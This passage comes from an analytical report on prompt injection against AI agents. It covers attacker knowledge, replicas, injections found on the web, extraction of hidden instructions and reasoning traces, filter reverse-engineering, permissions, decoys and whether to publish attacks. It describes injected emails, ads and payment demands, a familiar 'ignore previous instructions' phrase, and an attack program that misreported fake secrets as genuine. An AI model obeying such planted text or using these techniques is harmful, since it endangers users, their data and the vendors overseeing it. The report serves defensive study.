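OpenAI's harness gave its attackers more feedback than most outsiders would get. It could return everything the target did after reading the attack, verdicts from judge models, and the probability the target assigned to each piece of text it wrote. An attacker can use these probabilities to detect progress even when an attack fails. An outsider who sees only the agent's final reply would probably learn less from each query.

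### What studies tell the attacker

Published success rates depend on how much information the researchers gave the attacker:

| Experiment | What the attacker knew beforehand | What the attacker saw after a try |
|---|---|---|
| Arena (Dziemian and colleagues) | The whole preceding conversation, the exact harmful action required, and the tools used so far, but not their full definitions | The agent's response |
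| GPT-Red in training (Wallace and colleagues) | Usually the latest user message and the original file or tool result in which to place the attack | Sometimes everything the agent did, often with text probabilities |
| GPT-Red and the vending machine (Wallace and colleagues) | A description of the system | The simulated agent's tool calls |
| SEAL (Zhou and colleagues) | The general kind of task and the available tools, but not the model or the user's request | Results on a surrogate model only |

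One Arena scenario shows how much the extra information can help. A user asks an agent to check for urgent email, and the participant tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read. The participant knew that the message existed and exactly which tool call would mark it. Dziemian and colleagues point out that an outsider would first have to discover the message's identifier and the tool's name.

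For this reason, they call their success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That is reasonable given how much the attackers knew, but not given their skill, because GPT-Red later did far better than the human attackers in OpenAI's replica of the same competition. The Arena also gave the agent only one turn, so its results set no upper bound on what an attacker could achieve by adapting over a longer exchange.

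GPT-Red saw less of the conversation than the Arena's participants did, and during training it could not change files containing the user's standing instructions to the agent.

Zhou and colleagues gave their attacker less information but more control, because the attacker supplied one of the agent's tools. The attacker didn't know the user's request, so it practiced on a range of invented requests of the same general kind. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is realistic because task areas and tool interfaces are often public. Their attacks worked on several models other than the surrogate, so an attacker with this much control may not need to know which model the agent uses.

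None of these four experiments varied only the attacker's knowledge, so they don't show how much each piece of information helps. In the tests by Isbarov and colleagues on GitHub, placement mattered much more than wording, which suggests that knowing details of the harness can help an attacker more than practice. An attacker who knew which file the harness trusted would not have needed to find special wording.

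### What outsiders can learn about hidden components

How much an outsider can learn depends largely on whether the target is a public product. Anyone with an account can try inputs on a commercial assistant and will usually get the same model and filters as other customers. A company's internal agent may use the same model, but with instructions, tools and permissions that outsiders cannot test.

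Hidden instructions have often become public, as with the coding assistants that Xie and colleagues copied, and anyone can read the standard instructions in an open-source harness. Models sometimes output their instructions to users, but parts may be missing or made up, and an outsider may have no original to check against. Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, rates attempts to extract hidden instructions as critical in severity, partly because attackers could use the instructions to prepare later attacks.

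Vendors often announce the underlying model or let customers choose it. When a vendor does neither, the model's characteristic ways of answering can help outsiders distinguish between known candidates. This evidence is less reliable when the harness changes the answers' style or the product switches between models.

Filters are harder to observe directly, but an attacker can learn about their rules from the requests they allow and block. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports copying the filtering behavior of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with a rule-matching rate above 92%, for less than $85 in usage fees.

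Even an attacker who knew an agent's model, instructions and filters would not know what a particular user will ask, which documents the agent will open, or which actions its owner has allowed. Those details affect whether the attack reaches the agent and whether the resulting action takes effect.

### Proxy models and attack verification in MITRE ATLAS

The US nonprofit research organization MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS gives security teams a standard vocabulary for this kind of preparation, grouping attackers' techniques under broader aims called tactics. Learning a target's model family or hidden instructions falls under the Discovery tactic. Practicing on a replica falls under AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack before using it on the target.

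Two techniques in AI Attack Staging are especially relevant:

- *Create Proxy AI Model* means obtaining a stand-in for the target's model. An attacker can train one on materials gathered from the victim, train one to reproduce the target's outputs, or use an existing model.
- *Verify Attack* means checking that an attack works, either by querying the target or by using an offline copy. ATLAS warns that defenders may find this hard to detect, because the attacker may need very few queries or can work on the copy.

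In the Imprompter experiment, the downloaded open models were proxies for the commercial ones, and trying an attack on them was a form of verification. The simulated vending-machine agent does not fit neatly into the ATLAS category, which covers models, because OpenAI's attacker practiced on a copy of a whole deployment, including its tools.

ATLAS describes what attackers can do but not how often their attacks work. An attack that passes verification on a replica can still fail on the real system. When Isbarov and colleagues compared AgentDojo results with results on GitHub, most of the attacks that had succeeded in AgentDojo failed on GitHub.

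### Injections on the open web

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who chose how much the attacker would know. Injections planted on public websites show what people outside the laboratory are attempting. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that site owners and contributors, as well as adversaries, can plant instructions for AI systems.

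In 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Google searched for familiar injection phrases, used Gemini to classify the matches, and had people check the results. Many matches were articles about prompt injection. Most of the real injections were pranks, guidance on how to summarize a page, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away.

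Google found only a few injections meant to steal data, and these were simple. It also found instructions to delete a user's files but thought them unlikely to work. It saw little use of the advanced data-theft attacks that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not give the number of injections, so the increase may involve few pages.

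Unit 42 described 12 cases in March 2026, along with a scam advertisement that contained hidden instructions telling AI ad reviewers to approve it. Of the injections in its data, 85.2% relied on social engineering, such as a false claim of authority. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed AI ad reviewer.

A month later, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described injections that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for stock phrases. One was an instruction for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. The same website appears in Unit 42's report, so the two sets of cases overlap.

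### Tailored and generic injections

An injection can be specific about its goal without being tailored to its target. Sewani argues that the PayPal injection's exact amount, payment link and steps show that its author meant it for immediate use, but the amount and payment link contain no information about the model, harness or permissions of the agent that might read the page.

The scam advertisement is more specific because it targets AI systems that review ads. But the page contained 24 injection attempts that delivered much the same message in different ways. An author who had practiced on an accurate copy of one reviewer could have kept only the versions that worked. Including so many suggests that the author either did not know which would work or expected several different reviewers to read the page.

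A few of Sewani's examples refer to particular systems. One includes a string that he says imitates an internal control code at Anthropic, so writing it required some familiarity with Anthropic's models. Another is an instruction to delete a particular folder, which he thinks may hold backups. It could refer to a particular machine, but Sewani presents no evidence that the attacker had studied an agent there. Neither example shows that anyone practiced on a replica.

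The reports differ on how organized the people writing the injections are. Sewani found similar templates on several websites and infers "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". Google mostly saw individual website owners running experiments or playing pranks, although some of the promotional injections seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. People copying one another could also explain the similar wording. Either way, reusing a template across unrelated sites suggests that its users did not tailor it to one agent.

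Sewani also suggests that a harmless injection may have been a test of which AI systems would obey, before whoever wrote it used something more damaging. That would be practice on live targets instead of replicas. But he does not show that anyone collected the results, and without them the attackers would have learned nothing from the test.

Attackers can raise the chance that an agent reads their text without knowing anything about the agent's model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, in which attackers pushed their pages up the search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them. One page posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service.

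### Why tailored attacks may be missing from the reports

Searches for stock phrases are best at finding unpracticed attacks. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red used a familiar phrase about ignoring previous instructions early in its training, then moved on to more complex attacks. A person who practiced on a replica might likewise abandon such phrases, and the searches by Google and Forcepoint could then miss their attacks.

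Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose half of all planted injections are tailored, and a search finds 60% of the generic ones but only 3% of the tailored ones. The share of tailored injections among those found would be

(0.5 × 0.03) / (0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 5%

The public web is also an unlikely place for tailored attacks. Many different agents may read the same page, so its author has no single target to replicate. An attacker interested in one organization would have more reason to use an email, a shared document or a proposed change to its code. A public web archive would rarely contain emails or shared documents, and Google's search also left out most social media.

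The injections may have been unsophisticated partly because attackers had little to gain from improving them. Google notes that hijacked AI systems often failed to carry out harmful actions reliably. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more capable and attackers use them to automate their work.

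## What a defender gains by keeping secrets

An attacker who knows little about an agent will struggle to build an accurate replica of it, so vendors often hide their agents' instructions, reasoning and filters. Outsiders have recovered much of this material, and few experiments have measured how much secrecy reduces attacks. Limits on what an agent can do keep working after an attacker learns about them, but they can get in the way of useful work.

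### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not require secrecy, and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Cryptographers now take this to mean that a system should stay secure even when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. A key is short, and its owner can replace a stolen one much more easily than the design of a whole system.

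Secrecy can still help a defender, because an attacker who has to work out how a system operates spends time and money on it and may give up or get caught. But secrecy also discourages people who would have found and reported flaws.

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) turns this objection into a mathematical model. Hackers choose between examining an open system and a closed one, which costs more to examine. Good hackers report the flaws they find, while bad hackers exploit or sell them, which usually pays better. If examining the closed system costs $5,000, and a flaw is worth $2,000 to a good hacker and $50,000 to a bad one, only the bad hacker will examine it. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a bad one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

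The model fits AI agents imperfectly. It assumes that good hackers' reports lead to fixes, but a vendor that learns of an injection may have to retrain the agent, and a reworded injection may still work afterwards. Vendors also employ red-teamers who can see the whole system, so a closed agent does not depend only on outsiders to find its flaws. Park and Park know of no rigorous empirical test of the case against secrecy.

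### Hidden instructions and tool lists

A good key is hard to guess, hard to learn from the system's behavior and easy to replace. An agent's hidden instructions are hard to guess because they can run to thousands of words, but outsiders can often get the agent to reveal them.

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an automated agent to recover hidden instructions from 41 commercial models, with 20 attempts per model, and report success on all of them. They usually could not see the real instructions, so they counted a recovery as successful if different attempts gave similar answers. That is weaker evidence than a match with the original, because a model could invent the same answer repeatedly. In one case they could check, the instructions they recovered for part of Claude Code closely matched text that others had extracted from the software itself.

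Ordering a model to keep its instructions secret has had mixed results. In controlled tests on four models, Zheng and colleagues found that a simple order reduced the quality of the recovered text by only 6.0%. An order that also described common extraction techniques reduced it by 18.4%.

In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a defensive instruction protected the details of a system prompt better than its general meaning. The instruction reduced the overall similarity between the original prompt and the text recovered by their best method from 81% to 73%. It reduced the share of key terms recovered, such as those for the system's operations and rules, from 50% to 15%. Someone building a replica would probably miss those details. But Li and colleagues had not adapted their method to the defense, and an attacker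 who did might recover more.

Instructions were also harder to recover when they were longer or when the system showed users only a final answer. On six agents that operate phones, browsers or PCs, the study's best method recovered between 4% and 77% of the key terms.

Many instructions have already leaked. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) collects 407 sets of instructions, most of them leaked or reconstructed, from 62 vendors. For five Claude models, it compares the leaked text with the version Anthropic publishes. The leaked versions averaged 20,215 words, 6.6 times the length of the published ones, and most of their text was about tools and how to use them. Anthropic's published instructions therefore omit much of what a replica would need, and the leaks appear to supply it.

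Leaks can also mislead. Patsakis and colleagues could not verify the additional text. In one series of leaked Claude instructions, about 15,000 words changed from one version to the next, compared with 1,300 to 1,400 in the official series. They treat this as a sign that the leaked record is unreliable, not that Anthropic rewrote its instructions so heavily.

Researchers have built replicas from leaks anyway. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reconstructs the instructions of three assistants from leaks and, where available, official documents. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main source was a leak from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6.

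It is less clear how much knowing the instructions helps an attacker. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) points out that extracting instructions and overriding them are different goals, and success at one does not establish success at the other. When Li and colleagues tested the connection on a GPT-4o chatbot, a simple injection worked 13% of the time without the hidden instructions and 41% to 77% of the time when it included a recovered version.

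However, the injections with recovered instructions also used different wording. One extraction method recovered only 0.3% of the key terms, yet injections that included its output still succeeded 41% of the time. Knowledge of the instructions can hardly explain that increase, which probably came from the new wording or the extra text. Success rates were generally higher when the recovery was more accurate, so knowing the instructions may also help. A fairer test would keep the wording the same and add instructions from an unrelated system.

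### The identity of the model

A vendor that conceals which model it uses leaves an attacker with a fairly short list of candidates. If eight models are equally likely, the secret contains

log₂ 8 = 3 bits

of information, compared with 128 bits for a common type of encryption key. An attacker can practice on all eight models or look for an attack that works on most of them. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the organizers hid the models' names, and participants still beat all 13.

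An attacker may not be able to identify an agent's model by asking it. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, 26.8% of the models named the wrong developer. Concealment can therefore make an attacker do more work, especially when outsiders cannot query the agent at all. Replacing the model often stops old attacks, mainly because the new model behaves differently. This protection does not depend on keeping the replacement secret.

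### Hidden reasoning and the Atlas simulator

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Vendors usually hide this text or show only a summary, partly to stop competitors from training their own models on it. Hiding it may also make attacks harder to develop. Without the reasoning, an attacker may not be able to tell whether an agent never noticed an injection or considered it and rejected it.

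In the program OpenAI described in December 2025, its own automated attacker drafts an injection for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the agent as if it had encountered the injection, then gives the attacker a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the draft and tries again, often several times, before submitting a final version. OpenAI uses successful attacks to retrain the agent and improve the safeguards around it.

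In one example, the attacker wrote an email that an agent would find while drafting an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI reports that the program also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports.

OpenAI says access to the hidden reasoning gives its attacker an "asymmetric advantage" over outsiders, but it published no measurement of it. Measuring the advantage would require running the same attacker twice with the same number of tests, once when it can see the agent's reasoning and once when it can see only the agent's actions. OpenAI's attacker also benefits from access to the model's internals, knowledge of its defenses and a lot of computing power, any of which could explain the new strategies. The later experiments with GPT-Red showed that feedback helps an attacker, but they did not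 isolate the value of seeing the target's reasoning.

Outsiders may also be able to obtain the reasoning. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, recovered hidden reasoning from services run by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and reported the flaw to the companies. They had no originals to compare with the recovered text, but on 120 programming problems its length closely matched the length the services reported. *EchoCoT* (2026) reports near-verbatim recovery by a different method and finds that protective instructions were among the most effective practical defenses. Neither paper shows that attackers can use recovered reasoning to write better prompt injections.

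Hiding the reasoning also created a risk for users. The services returned it in encrypted form, and some developers posted these encrypted blocks online along with records of their work. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks and found 182 passwords, access keys and other credentials. The developers could not read the blocks, so they could not have checked them for secrets.

### Filters and query limits

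An attacker who copies a filter, as Yao and colleagues did, can discard drafts that would fail without alerting the vendor.

Some filters still work when the attacker knows about them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defenses against an attacker that learned from each response and tried to extract secret information. Every defense that relied on the model's obedience eventually failed, but a fixed program that scanned each response for the secret before delivering it never failed. Such a program can protect only information the defender can specify in advance. It would not detect an unwanted purchase, for example.

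The failed defenses included delimiters, which are markers that separate instructions from other text. A defender could randomize the markers for every request, making them as hard to guess and as easy to replace as a key. But they would protect less reliably than a key, because a model may follow an injected instruction even if the markers are intact.

Limits on repeated queries don't need to be secret either. In the Arena, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of leveling off. About 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. If every attempt had that chance independently, the probability of at least one success in n attempts would be

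1 − 0.995ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 5% in 10 attempts, 39% in 100 and 99% in 1,000. A strict limit on attempts would therefore stop many attackers, but a limit of 1,000 would stop very few.

An attacker can get around a query limit by opening more accounts or by practicing on a replica. But an attacker who can send only a few queries to the real agent has less chance to find and correct the replica's errors, so query limits may make other secrets more valuable. Query limits are less useful for protecting the agent's instructions. Zheng and colleagues needed an average of 4.8 conversational turns to recover the instructions of closed models, and a limit below that would frustrate ordinary users.

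### Limits that work even when attackers know them

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents need the same protections as other computer systems. These include least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs, and complete mediation, which checks every attempt to use that access. For example, an agent that can read a calendar but cannot send email will not email the calendar to a stranger, even if a prompt injection gets it to try.

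A designer can also separate untrusted content from control of the agent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) studies agents that plan their steps before carrying them out. A trusted monitor, separate from the model, allows or denies every tool call, including calls that read untrusted content.

The paper defines security by comparing what an attacker can learn with and without an injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a supplier the office's delivery address. The supplier would learn the address without an injection, so it does not count as a leak. If an injection in the supplier's message also makes the agent reveal the office's bank balance, the balance counts as a leak because the normal task would not have revealed it. With this definition, nobody has to write a separate policy for each task listing what the agent may disclose.

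Secrecy mainly makes it harder for attackers to find text that the agent will obey, while permissions determine whether the resulting action takes effect. Suppose a deployed agent obeys 20% of attacks while its instructions are secret and 40% after they leak. If nothing blocks its actions, the leak raises the attacks' success rate from 20% to 40%. If permissions block nine in ten harmful actions, the rate rises from 2% to 4%, so permissions reduce both the original risk and the increase caused by the leak.

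Permissions work poorly when the harmful action resembles the agent's normal work. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose actions like this for the Arena, such as marking an important email as read, which an agent that manages a mailbox needs permission to do. The vending-machine agent that GPT-Red attacked had to be able to change prices. A minimum price for each product would have prevented the $0.50 sales, but someone would have had to anticipate the problem.

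Restrictions can also make an agent less useful, as the protective systems that Damianakis and Psounis tested did, but the effect depends on the restriction. Changing one setting on GitHub stopped several attacks without preventing any of the legitimate tasks.

OpenAI's advice to Atlas users mostly follows the same approach. The company recommends that they keep the agent logged out of websites when it does not need an account, give it specific tasks, and check any action it asks them to confirm. None of these precautions requires secrecy, though the last one depends on the user noticing a bad request.

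### Decoys

A defender can also feed an attacker false information. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ordinary web applications, with AI agents as the attackers instead of the targets, so its results are only indirect evidence about prompt injection.

Before each attack, Claude Opus 4.8 read the application's code and planned fake pages and fake credentials. During the attack, a router watched for anyone who used them or tried to exploit a likely weak point. It sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. A second version also generated decoys during the attack and had stricter rules for diverting visitors.

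The table shows how many real applications the attackers compromised. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies had already used.

| Attacker and tasks | No defense | Planned decoys | Planned and live decoys, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

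Nine of ARTEX's 40 runs against the planned decoys on the first set of tasks were missing or invalid. ARTEX had no successes in the 51 valid runs across both sets, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7%.

The decoys mostly redirected ARTEX's attacks instead of preventing them. With planned decoys, its attacks worked on the isolated copy in 14 of the first 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The router typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests. Until then, ARTEX could reach the real application, so a faster attack might have succeeded.

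ARTEX also gave its operators false information, reporting a fake secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks across both versions of the defense. In five of those reports, it correctly identified one decoy but accepted another as genuine. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a fake secret in 80 runs.

The fake credentials are like a key in that the defender replaces them for every run. An attacker who knows that a site uses decoys still does not know which credentials are fake. But the experiment did not test the defense against attackers who knew how it worked. The attackers were told to be skeptical of convenient shortcuts, but not whether decoys were present or how to detect them.

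Roh and colleagues also did not compare the decoys with blocking the same visitors, and they analyzed only one run per task for each defense. Their router could always tell which requests came from the attacker, but a real attacker could change identity and start again. An innocent user diverted by mistake would stay on the fake site. A program that imitated ordinary browsing was never diverted, but it only followed links and did not log in, search or upload files.

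### The dispute over publishing attacks

Researchers disagree about how much to reveal about attacks that work. The Arena's organizers withheld most of their attack texts, releasing only 95 that had beaten Qwen3 VL but no closed model. They gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the UK and US government institutes the full set. They described reusable templates only in general terms "to prevent misuse".

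The best reason to keep successful attacks secret is that one text can threaten many products before vendors have time to respond. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other models, and a weakness in a model may last until the next version. Attackers can also adopt published tools quickly. ARTEX was released as open-source software in July 2026, and according to Roh and colleagues, criminal and espionage groups were using it by late August. Its developer withdrew it in October. But ARTEX is a complete attack program, so its spread is weak evidence of how attackers would use a list of old injections.

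The 95 published texts worked on Qwen3 VL, so anyone running an agent on that model could still be vulnerable to them.

GitInject calls for reports that others can reproduce in full, including the exact attack text. Its best reason is that readers otherwise cannot tell whether an attack would work in practice. It cites a report that claimed success against four coding tools but demonstrated it on only one. An attack may also depend on an unusually broad permission, which a short description could easily omit.

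The two groups partly study different kinds of weakness. GitInject examines particular configurations, which an owner can often correct before anyone publishes the details, much as OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The Arena's attacks exploit weaknesses in models, and an attack text that no longer works on one company's model may still work on another's. Waiting for a fix before publishing therefore resolves much of the dispute about configurations, but less of the dispute about models.

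As a partial solution, the Arena's organizers published their test software without most of the attack texts and will run the full set against other models on request. Outsiders can compare models without receiving the attacks, but they cannot examine each text or check how the organizers judged it. Withholding the texts also helps keep them out of training data, so that models do not do well on the test merely by recognizing them.
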